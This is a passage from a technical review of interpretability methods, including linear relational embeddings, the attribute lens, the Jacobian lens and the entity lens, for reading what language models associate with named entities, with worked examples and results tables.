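The first term on the right, the anchor, is the average output for the reference subjects, so it is the same for every new subject. The second term depends on how the new subject differs from the references. It includes a constant, $-\beta \operatorname{mean}_i J_i s_i$, which Rohweder and colleagues count as part of the anchor in some of their experiments. If $\beta$ is too small, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

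An invented example with two coordinates shows the effect. Suppose that the first coordinate of the output is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar", and ignore normalisation. The two reference subjects are both guitarists:

$$s_1 = (1, 0), \quad J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f(s_1) = (2, 3)$$

$$s_2 = (0, 1), \quad J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad f(s_2) = (1, 5)$$

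The new subject is a trumpeter with the state $s = (2, 1.2)$. The anchor is the average of the two outputs, $(1.5, 4)$. The differences from the references are $s - s_1 = (1, 1.2)$ and $s - s_2 = (2, 0.2)$. Multiplying each difference by its reference's Jacobian gives $(1, 1.2)$ and $(2, 0.6)$, which average to $(1.5, 0.9)$.

| $\beta$ | Anchor | Scaled subject term | Output | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
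| 1 | (1.5, 4.0) | (1.5, 0.9) | (3.0, 4.9) | guitar |
| 5 | (1.5, 4.0) | (7.5, 4.5) | (9.0, 8.5) | trumpet |

The subject term favors "trumpet" at both settings, but at $\beta = 1$ it is too small to outweigh the guitarists' anchor. The top token changes once $\beta$ exceeds about 4.2.

The 2023 formula leaves $b$ unscaled, so the same numbers give a different output at $\beta = 5$, $(11, 14.5)$, and "guitar" still ranks first. It multiplies all of $Ws$ by $\beta$, including what the new subject shares with the references, while the later formula multiplies only the difference between them. The two formulas agree at $\beta = 1$, but a value of $\beta$ that works well in one may not work well in the other.

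Hernandez and colleagues used one value of the factor for each model. Merullo and colleagues chose a value for each relation to avoid putting particular relations at a disadvantage, and Rohweder and colleagues also chose one per relation.

### The 2023 experiments on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues built LREs for the 47 relations in their dataset. For each relation they drew eight examples at random, computed the map, and tested it on other subjects for which GPT-J gave the correct object. They repeated this 24 times with different examples and averaged the results. Their main measure was faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token equals the model's answer:

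$$\operatorname{argmax}_t\, D(f(s))_t = \operatorname{argmax}_t\, D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t$$

Here $D$ is the final normalisation and unembedding, and $t$ runs over the vocabulary. They used a separate layer for each relation, generally the one that worked best when they inverted the map to edit the subject's state.

They report robust LREs for 48% of the relations. The threshold appears to be 60% faithfulness, which 22 of the 46 relations in their table of individual results exceed. A threshold of 50% would raise the count to 31. The other relations fall along a continuous range, so 48% doesn't mark a natural division between linear and non-linear relations.

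To see whether simpler maps would work as well, they compared the LRE with the logit lens, translation by an average difference, linear regression on eight examples, and an LRE that takes the name's input embedding instead of its hidden state.

The LRE on hidden states was the most faithful in all four categories of relation. Translation, which only adds a constant, did poorly, so the matrix matters. The weak results for input embeddings suggest that the map depends on attributes that the early layers add to the name, which fits the enrichment account.

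The linear approximation outperforms regression because each Jacobian describes how the output responds to a change in any direction, including directions in which the eight examples don't differ. Regression uses only the eight pairs of vectors, and infinitely many matrices with 16 million entries fit them perfectly. The comparison shows that derivatives make better use of a few examples, but not that regression would do worse with thousands.

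For some relations, every linear method failed. GPT-J could name the chief executives of at least 69 companies, but no method exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation, at any layer or with any sample of examples. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear procedure for such facts. They noticed that the worst relations tend to have names of people or companies as objects, and suggested that the sets of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

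The size of the answer set can't be the whole explanation. The LRE for past tenses reached 95% with 76 different answers in the dataset, and the one for comparatives reached 98% with 57. The LRE from stars to constellations reached 41%, although there are only 31 constellations. Inflected forms may be easier because they resemble the base word, as "closed" resembles "close", whereas a company's name doesn't suggest who runs it.

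High scores also need careful interpretation when a relation has few possible objects. The map from occupations to stereotyped genders was 98% faithful, but there were only two possible answers. For first names and gender, Hernandez and colleagues selected the input embedding as the layer, before any enrichment, so LRE reads a property of the word itself rather than something the model retrieves about a person.

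### The 2026 re-measurement on OLMo-3-7B

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found a similar spread. Faithfulness was 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. The table compares their results with those for GPT-J.

| Relation | Distinct objects | GPT-J, 2023 | OLMo-3-7B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 92% |
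| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 88% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65% | 92% |
| Person's instrument | 6 | 59% | 89% |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58% | 40% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 54% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 7% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% | 5% |

The relations with the highest and lowest scores scored nearly the same on both models, although the models have different developers and training data. Many relations in the middle scored much higher on OLMo-3-7B, but differences in method may account for some of the gap. Rohweder and colleagues used the other form of the scale factor, tuned their settings on the scored subjects and included facts that the model gets wrong.

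The figure for capitals corresponds to 21 of 24 countries, but fewer than ten of those 24 were new to the map, because the score includes the eight used as solved examples in the prompt and the eight used as references. The result for fathers doesn't have this problem, since that relation has 991 entries.

### The attribute lens

Once an LRE exists for a relation, a user can apply it to other hidden states. The *attribute lens*, defined by Hernandez and colleagues, applies one relation's LRE to the state $h$ at every layer and every position of a text and decodes the result, $D(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$. The output is a grid with one word in each cell, shaded by that word's probability.

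Their example is the text "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was a United States senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. With the LRE for sports, the grid shows where in the network GPT-J's states yield "basketball". With the LRE for universities, the same states yield his university. Replacing the LRE with the identity turns the grid into an ordinary logit lens display. An attribute lens often recovered the true capital from prompts that repeated a falsehood about Oslo.

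The experimenter estimates the LRE at one layer, at the last token of subjects' names, but the attribute lens applies it to states from other layers and to words that aren't subjects. The anchor also pushes the output toward a typical object of the relation. A sports LRE may therefore return a sport for a word unrelated to athletes, so a plausible word in a cell is informative only if it differs from what the lens returns for unrelated text.

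### How often subject and object appear together in pretraining

Merullo and colleagues asked why some relations are more linear than others. They expected a relation to be more linear if its subjects and objects had often appeared together in the model's training data. They tested this on 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of an earlier OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Because OLMo's developers publish its training data and intermediate versions of the model, Merullo and colleagues could examine eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and count how often each subject-object pair had appeared in the same training sequence by each stage.

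They judged an LRE mainly by how often an edit based on its inverse changed the model's prediction to another subject's object. They preferred this measure to faithfulness because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost every prompt, and an LRE can easily match that answer.

The average number of co-occurrences for a relation correlated with the success of these edits at $r = 0.82$. The correlations with the frequency of subjects alone and of objects alone were weaker, at 0.66 and 0.59. Above a certain average count, editing succeeded more than 90% of the time:

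| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The stage of training made little difference. If a relation had passed the threshold by an early checkpoint, its LRE was already good. Larger models may need fewer exposures, but three models are too few to establish this. Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs, so it isn't a strict requirement.

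Frequency also affects whether the model knows a fact, so the pattern might reflect knowledge and not linearity. The two are closely related. In the final OLMo-7B, editing success and accuracy on prompts with five solved examples differed by 11 percentage points on average. But the model can learn rare facts without representing them in a form that the LRE can capture. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, while edits with the LRE succeeded in only 44% of cases.

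The evidence is correlational, and Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions without training new models on altered data. The correlation was also much lower, at 0.42, for eight commonsense relations, perhaps because a model can learn what a historian does without seeing "researching history" and "historian" side by side.

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OLMo-3-7B, using faithfulness and counting documents instead of training sequences. Across their 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone and 0.14 with the frequency of the subject. Rank correlations compare the order of the relations, not their exact values, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But they suggest that co-occurrence explains less of the variation in faithfulness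 than the 0.82 for editing would imply. Rohweder and colleagues propose that faithfulness depends largely on how readily the subject's state evokes the answer, and they could partly predict faithfulness without using the relation.

Frequency seems to matter within a single relation too. Rohweder and colleagues collected 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B correctly names both cities. With the scale factor fixed at 3, the LRE for capitals was right for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. Some errors were recognisable associations, such as "Paris" for Morocco and Ivory Coast and "Geneva" for Switzerland. In other cases the LRE returned the country's own name.

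Merullo and colleagues also used the quality of an LRE to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training data. They trained a regression model on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, where it estimated an object's frequency to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the language model's accuracy and output probabilities. For co-occurrence counts, it barely improved on guessing the average. So the strong link between co-occurrence and linearity holds for relations as a whole, but is little help in estimating how often one particular pair appeared in the training data.

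### Variation across models, layers and phrasings

The linear approximation is most faithful for broadly the same relations in different models. Hernandez and colleagues ranked the relations by faithfulness in three models. The ranking for GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for GPT-2-XL, a smaller model, and at 0.71 with the ranking for LLaMA-13B, a larger one. The correlation between GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B was lower, at 0.58.

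Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, studied this variation with a different kind of test. They used whole sentences instead of entities, and asked about four properties: tense, truthfulness, language and subjectivity. For tense, the model reads a sentence together with an instruction to classify it as past, present or future, and assigns each answer a probability. A linear probe then tries to reproduce those probabilities from the hidden state that the model computes for the sentence alone:

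$$p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot s + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot s + b_{y'})}$$

Here $y$ is one of the permitted answers, and training chooses the weights $w_y$ and constants $b_y$. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The probe is therefore not a training-free readout, but it can show whether there is a linear map that an LRE fails to find.

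For tense, the error was about 0.02 in Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and about 0.23 in Gemma 2 (2 billion), so a linear map reproduced the larger model's answers almost exactly and the smaller model's only roughly. Both tense and truthfulness were largely linear, while the results for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model. Valer and colleagues report that their probe detected linear properties that an LRE missed. A low LRE score can therefore mean that the averaged Jacobian is a poor estimate, and doesn't prove that the model's computation is non-linear. This weakens Hernandez and colleagues' conclusion about company executives, although no one has shown that a better linear map exists for that relation.

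A good fit can also be trivial. If a model gives every sentence the same probabilities, a probe with zero weights and suitable constants reproduces them perfectly. Valer and colleagues compute a separate score to detect such cases. An LRE's fit is similarly trivial when the model gives nearly all subjects the same answer and the anchor alone is enough to match it.

Faithfulness also depends on the layer. For the sports that athletes play, GPT-J's LRE was faithful from layer 7 to layer 17 of 28 and then became much less so. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the later layers discard information about the subject to predict the next word, which might be "plays" after "Lionel Messi". To test this, they removed the relation from the prompt, so that each line read "LeBron James basketball" and the sport became the next word after the name. Faithfulness then kept rising in the later layers,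 as it should if their explanation is right.

The best layer also depends on the property. The layers that Hernandez and colleagues selected in GPT-J ranged from the input embedding to layer 11. In OLMo-3-7B, layer 17 was the best of six candidate layers for 15 of the 28 relations. Valer and colleagues found that surface features become linear in early layers, while more abstract properties are most linear in the middle layers.

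Hernandez and colleagues tried several wordings for four relations and found that the wording made little difference. The LRE for capitals scored between 84% and 87% with four prompts, including "The capital of {} is" and "What is the capital of {}? It is the city of". For occupations, the range was 41% to 46%. Valer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effects of rephrasing varied. One likely reason is that they also changed the permitted answers, for example from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", whereas every wording of the question about capitals has the same city as its answer.

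### Separate relations or shared properties

An LRE for birthplaces may read birthplaces specifically or return whichever country the subject's hidden state indicates most strongly. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If the maps encode separate relations, each should work only on its own subjects. They used GPT-J, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and scored the maps against the gold object, although they call the result faithfulness.

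In the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on a different one. The researchers then built an extended set of 79 relations, with deliberate overlaps in meaning, and found groups whose maps were largely interchangeable:

- Maps for the stereotyped gender of occupations, university degrees and character traits scored around 65% on one another's subjects. The map for occupations did better on character traits than the map built for them.
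- Maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit scored about 30% on either relation.
- Several relations with countries as objects formed a group, even though their subjects ranged from landmarks to languages.
- Another group contained relations whose map only has to copy part of the subject, such as the company that makes a chip or the mathematician after whom a theorem is named.

Between groups, scores were close to zero. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country" or "gender", and don't encode precise relations. If so, an LRE for "was born in" that returns "France" for a person is good evidence that the state associates the person with France, but weaker evidence that it records France as the birthplace. The result is more specific than a logit lens reading because the relation prompt narrows the answer to a country, but it doesn't establish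 the relation needed for a full triple.

Some results complicate this account. The researchers had expected all gender relations to form one group, but they formed two, one for occupations and similar roles and one for the names of actors, athletes and other people. The grouping therefore depends on the kind of subject as well as the property. Relations about age, which they had also expected to group together, did not overlap. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, but only because of spelling, since "fastest" starts with the same letter as "fast".

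The maps in this test may also differ from standard LREs. Christ and colleagues say they generally fit maps by training, and they use Jacobians for some baselines, but they don't state clearly which kind of map they applied across relations.

They found the same redundancy when they compressed the maps. Storing all 47 matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. They trained a single compact tensor network to generate every relation's map from a set of shared components. Versions with fewer than a million parameters predicted the objects more accurately than the separate Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%, but part of this gain comes from training on the correct objects. On subjects not seen in training, the network averaged 42% across the extended relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common object.

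The network could also produce a working map for a relation missing from its training set, but only when the set contained a relation so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 9", the network generated maps for unseen additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time.

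## Reading with a Jacobian averaged over many texts

An LRE reads a single relation, so finding out what a hidden state contains requires choosing the relations in advance and building a map for each. The Jacobian lens, developed by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, averages derivatives over ordinary text instead of prompts about one kind of fact, so it isn't tied to a relation. This produces one matrix per layer, which can read any state at that layer, including the state at the end of a name.

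### The procedure

Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ for the last layer. The matrix for layer $\ell$ is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The procedure is:

1. Run the model on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining data.
2. In each text, compute how a small change in the state at position $t$ alters the last-layer states at $t$ and at every later position.
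3. Average these Jacobians over both positions and over all the texts.
4. To read a state $h_\ell$, multiply it by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding: $\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$.

In step 2, a single backward pass can differentiate one output coordinate summed over the whole text, so each pair of positions doesn't need a separate computation. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the derivative at position $t$ leaves out all outputs before $t$. The procedure still takes one pass per coordinate per text, or about four million passes for a model with 4,096 coordinates, although they can run in batches. Once the averaged Jacobian is computed, each reading takes one matrix multiplication.

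A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to output words for a concept and how the model uses that concept in that text. Averaging over texts keeps mainly the general tendency. Averaging over the starting position $t$ removes the dependence on where the state occurs and which word it belongs to, and averaging over the later position $t'$ removes the dependence on when the model would output the word.

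### Comparison with the logit lens and the LRE

| | Logit lens | LRE | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix applied to the state | None (identity) | Average Jacobian, scaled by $\beta$ | Average Jacobian |
| Source of the average | None | Eight prompts for one relation | 1,000 general texts |
| Position of the measured effect | None | End of the relation prompt | Current and all later positions |
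| Added constant | None | The anchor | None |

The logit lens uses directions at layer $\ell$ unchanged, while the Jacobian lens estimates how they translate into directions at the last layer. The LRE makes a similar estimate for one relation and one target position.

Because the Jacobian lens has no constant term, it needs no scale factor. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by a number changes only the length of the result, which the normalisation removes. For the same reason, the lens can't return a typical object of the relation just because an anchor raises its score. But $J_\ell$ multiplies the whole state, including the part that all names of the same type share, so words that fit any athlete or any country can still rank highly. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues addresses this with reference entities of one type.

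### What the lens returns for a name

At the end of a name, the lens returns words that the state makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later, on average across many kinds of text. It doesn't show how these words are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present but not how the model connects them.

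The lists also include loose associations. When Claude had read only "shark", the first word in a list, the reading contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the reading consisted mostly of words for animals, so a reading reflects the earlier text as well as the current word.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, explains why the lens should work for facts about entities. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", enrichment adds "basketball" to the state at "Jordan". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later, so derivatives at later positions should reveal it even when the next-token prediction does not. The reviewer offers this as a mental model and doesn't test it on a collection of entities.

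A plain ranking can be repetitive because related tokens have similar directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use a sparse decomposition, which looks for the nonnegative weighted sum of a few token directions that best approximates the state. In the middle layers, about 25 directions typically contribute more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance in the states beyond what random directions explain, so the reading misses most of a state's content.

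The model uses some of this unread content. When a text called for an adjective as its next word, Claude supplied one, but no label such as "adjective" appeared in the readings. The label did appear, at three positions, when a question before the same text asked for the part of speech. An attribute's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Legible layers

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth. Readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they contain recognisable concepts, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token.

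On a prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively deeper layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 onward, skipping the intermediate step. Its training rewards this because the lens learns to predict the final output.

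Gurnee and colleagues then built six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. They scored each lens by how highly it ranked that concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. Of these tasks, answering factual questions is the most similar to reading entity attributes, so the Jacobian lens may also have a modest advantage there.

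Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the noisy early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. This matters for entities because the neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that enrichment starts in the first few layers. If the same holds in Claude, the lens can't show how enrichment begins.

### Variants of the average

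Most changes to the procedure had little effect on the scores:

- **Target layer.** The default for Sonnet 4.5 differentiates the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.
- **Frozen attention.** A change in a state can alter where later positions attend as well as what they receive. Holding the attention weights fixed leaves only the second effect. This made little difference to the readings, but ablating the resulting directions sometimes had a larger effect on the model's output.
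- **Present or future only.** One version measures the effect only at the current position, with attention between positions switched off. Another measures it only at later positions.
- **Fewer texts.** With only 10 texts, the lens already did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens. More texts brought modest gains.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to these choices. According to the review, the same experiments suggest that most of the measured gain comes from later positions, because versions restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens. But the scores count a success at any layer, and the logit lens works well in late layers, so the scores may hide an advantage of the current-position versions in earlier layers.

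### Tests on other models

The reviewer worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to rebuild the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using 25 texts. They skipped the first four tokens of each text because the states there were unusually large. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspellings, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. The reviewer suggests that the failures may be due to experimental error or the weaker model.

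The results on factual questions were ambiguous. In prompts where the model has to identify France before it can answer "Paris", changing the direction for the answer worked better than changing the direction for the intermediate country. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy and that the model's representations of pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related. If so, a reading of "France" may partly reflect "Paris", and the lens would show an association but not a separate step of reasoning.

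*J-Space* (2026), an independent article on the lens, gives a smaller example from Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer model from Google. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This agrees with the results on Claude, but it comes from a single prompt with a known answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also report readings they can't interpret, and they haven't measured how common these are. The reviewer expects many false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

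### A short-horizon account

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain what the averaged matrix captures. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat it as a transfer operator that maps a current state to the expected future output. Let $h$ be the current state and $y$ the average of the last-layer states from that position onward. The linear map that best predicts $y$ from $h$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

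$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. Under that condition, the lens gives the best linear prediction of the model's representation at its output. When the distribution isn't Gaussian, the two matrices differ, and even $W^*$ can't reproduce the nonlinear parts of the model's computation. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, which could explain the noisy readings from early layers.

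The Gaussian condition is a serious weakness. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states have heavy tails, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The identity also conflicts with the review's explanation for the tuned lens's poor results, which is that regression picks up everything correlated with a concept, while a derivative measures only the effect of the concept itself. With Gaussian states and the same target, the two methods would give the same matrix. Their results may therefore differ because the states are not Gaussian, or because the tuned lens has a different target, the output at the current position.

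Yan and colleagues also asked which pairs of positions dominate the average. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian,

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rVert^2,$$

and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some lie on the diagonal, where a state affects the output at its own position. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones.

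They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using 200 texts. The next-token score in the table is the number of consecutive final layers at which the lens gives the true next token. Each concept score is the number of combinations of layer and position at which an unspoken concept is in the top ten.

| Pairs kept | Next-token score | Concept score, six tasks | Concept score, factual questions |
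|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Top 20% by energy | 1.00 | 22.1 | 16.4 |
| Top 1% by energy | 0.98 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Diagonal only | 1.00 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| All except the diagonal | 0.63 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping the top 20% of pairs by energy raised the average concept score, but keeping only the top 1% lowered it, and neither filter helped with factual questions. Removing the diagonal also lowered the average score, although Yan and colleagues had hoped it would isolate the concepts. On factual questions, keeping only the diagonal hurt performance, but removing it did not. This fits the review's claim that effects on later positions matter most for facts. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

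If a few strong, mostly nearby effects dominate the average, the lens should miss attributes that the model tends to mention only much later. For example, a musician's instrument often comes up soon after the musician's name, but the father's name rarely does. The lens should also miss attributes that depend on a combination of features the model has yet to process. In an early layer, "Michael" and "Jordan" may lead to basketball only together, but a linear map can only add their separate effects.

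### A coherence account

Ostrow and colleagues start from the observation that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it. In four open language models, the average had clearly different singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, from those of the individual Jacobians. Ostrow and colleagues therefore asked which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ in the hidden state, they show that

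$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the output. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if the effect is the same at every later token, and lower if effects at different distances cancel. The context coherence $\rho_c$ is 1 if the effect is the same in every text, and lower if effects in different texts cancel.

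Suppose that we measure a change's effect on the score of a single word, one and two tokens later. These invented cases show how the factors combine:

| Effect one and two tokens later | $a$ | $\rho_\tau$ | $\rho_c$ | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 in every text | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +4 and −2 in every text | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 and +2 in half the texts, −2 and −2 in the rest | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
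| +8 and +8 in one text out of eight, no effect in the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second direction has a larger average effect than the first but receives half the weight, because its effect reverses. The third disappears completely.

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences generated by three hidden variables. They could control how long each variable persisted, how quickly it changed and how much its meaning depended on context. When they varied persistence or speed, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly all runs. When they varied dependence on context, the order was also as predicted, but the results were noisier. They also proposed a modified lens that gives more weight to effects that change rapidly from token to token, and it worked as intended in the same artificial setting. These results do not show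 how well the theory predicts readings in a large language model.

For entities, the theory implies that the lens should favor attributes that affect much of the text after a name, such as an athlete's sport or a person's nationality. The lens should give less weight to words that matter only immediately after the name, such as "Jr", which the logit lens ranked highly for Mark Messier. It should also miss a direction that makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others.

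Attributes tied to a single relation resemble the last row of the table. If a direction raises "Paris" only when the text requires a birthplace, averaging over many texts that don't require one dilutes its effect but does not cancel it. An LRE avoids this dilution because all its prompts are about the same relation. The Jacobian lens should therefore be better at showing what an entity is generally associated with than at recovering one particular fact. Neither theoretical paper tests these predictions on named entities.

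### Attributes of more than one token

Each direction in the lens belongs to one token, so the lens can't return a name or phrase longer than one token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". The limit depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", and the reviewer's team found these tokens in readings of ambiguous sentences.

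Gurnee and colleagues propose a *template lens* for words longer than one token. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes passages that end just before the word would appear. The word's template is the average hidden state at the end of those passages, adjusted for the mean and covariance of the states across all words. The lens ranked unspoken concepts about equally well whether they were one, two, three or four tokens long, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer ones. But someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

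Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid the fixed vocabulary with a method called Concept Lens:

1. Take tokens from the Jacobian lens ranking as possible first tokens, and have the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original text in the prompt. "Black" might become "black hole".
2. Put each phrase in a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. Average the states in that sentence, after subtracting what they have in common across phrases.
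3. Use the Jacobian matrices to convert this average into a direction at the layer of interest.
4. Rank phrases and single tokens together by how closely their directions match the original state's.

The method trains no additional model, although it calibrates the weights for the average in step 2 on single-token words. Gong and colleagues tested it in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that require an unspoken phrase as an intermediate step. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". The correct intermediate phrase was in the top ten in at least one layer of a chosen middle range for 36.6% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Starting from a different single-token readout, the R-lens, raised the figure to 54.5%.

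The main difficulty is proposing the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the lens. For a named entity, the model can also propose phrases in step 1 from its general knowledge of the name, whether or not the state being read contains them. A plausible proposal is therefore not evidence about that state. Only the score in step 4 compares the phrase with the state.

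## Reading what the model associates with one entity, without naming a relation

The entity lens, which Rohweder and colleagues introduced in October 2026, averages derivatives over entities of one type, whereas the Jacobian lens averages them over all kinds of text and an LRE averages them over prompts about one relation. To read what a model associates with Russia, the entity lens uses derivatives taken at other countries, in a prompt that could introduce almost any fact about a country. The user has to know that Russia is a country but doesn't have to choose a relation.

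### Two versions of the lens

The prompt is "{} is known for", with the entity's name in the gap. The procedure is:

1. Choose several reference entities of the same type as the entity of interest, such as eight other countries.
2. Put each reference in the prompt, run the model, and record the hidden state $s_i$ at the last token of the name. In OLMo-3-7B, the state always comes from layer 17.
3. Let $f$ be the function from that state to the last-layer state at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the word after "for". Take its Jacobian $J_i$ at $s_i$.
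4. Put the entity of interest in the same prompt and record its state $s_e$.
5. Combine the Jacobians with $s_e$ in one of the two ways below, then apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding.

The *noncontrastive* entity lens multiplies the whole state by each Jacobian, and the *contrastive* entity lens multiplies only the difference between the entity and each reference:

$$\mathrm{NEL}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[J_i s_e], \qquad \mathrm{CEL}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,[J_i (s_e - s_i)]$$

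If every Jacobian were the identity matrix, the first formula would give the logit lens and the second the differential logit lens.

The contrastive formula is the subject term of an LRE, computed under a neutral prompt. It leaves out the anchor, so like the Jacobian lens it needs no scale factor. Rohweder and colleagues also tried keeping the anchor. They chose the scale factor $\beta$ on 15 relations, tested it on the other 13, and repeated this for 2,000 random splits. The anchored version predicted LRE faithfulness better than the plain one in only 1% of the splits.

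### Why the two versions can name different tokens

The numerical example from the LRE section used two guitarists as references and a trumpeter with state $(2, 1.2)$ as the new subject. The first coordinate is the score for "trumpet" and the second is the score for "guitar". Suppose the neutral prompt produces the same states and Jacobians.

| Version | Product with $J_1$ | Product with $J_2$ | Average | Top token |
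|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncontrastive | (2.0, 1.2) | (2.0, 3.6) | (2.0, 2.4) | guitar |
| Contrastive | (1.0, 1.2) | (2.0, 0.6) | (1.5, 0.9) | trumpet |

The two averages differ by $(0.5, 1.5)$. This difference is the average of $J_i s_i$, that is, what the noncontrastive formula gives when each reference takes the place of the new subject. It mostly favors "guitar", so subtracting it leaves "trumpet" ranked first.

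Rohweder and colleagues use Russia to explain their motivation. A model associates Russia with "Europe", but it does the same for Spain and Italy. The researchers wanted the associations, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin", that set Russia apart from reference countries like these. They expected these distinctive associations to be the ones that make a relation linear.

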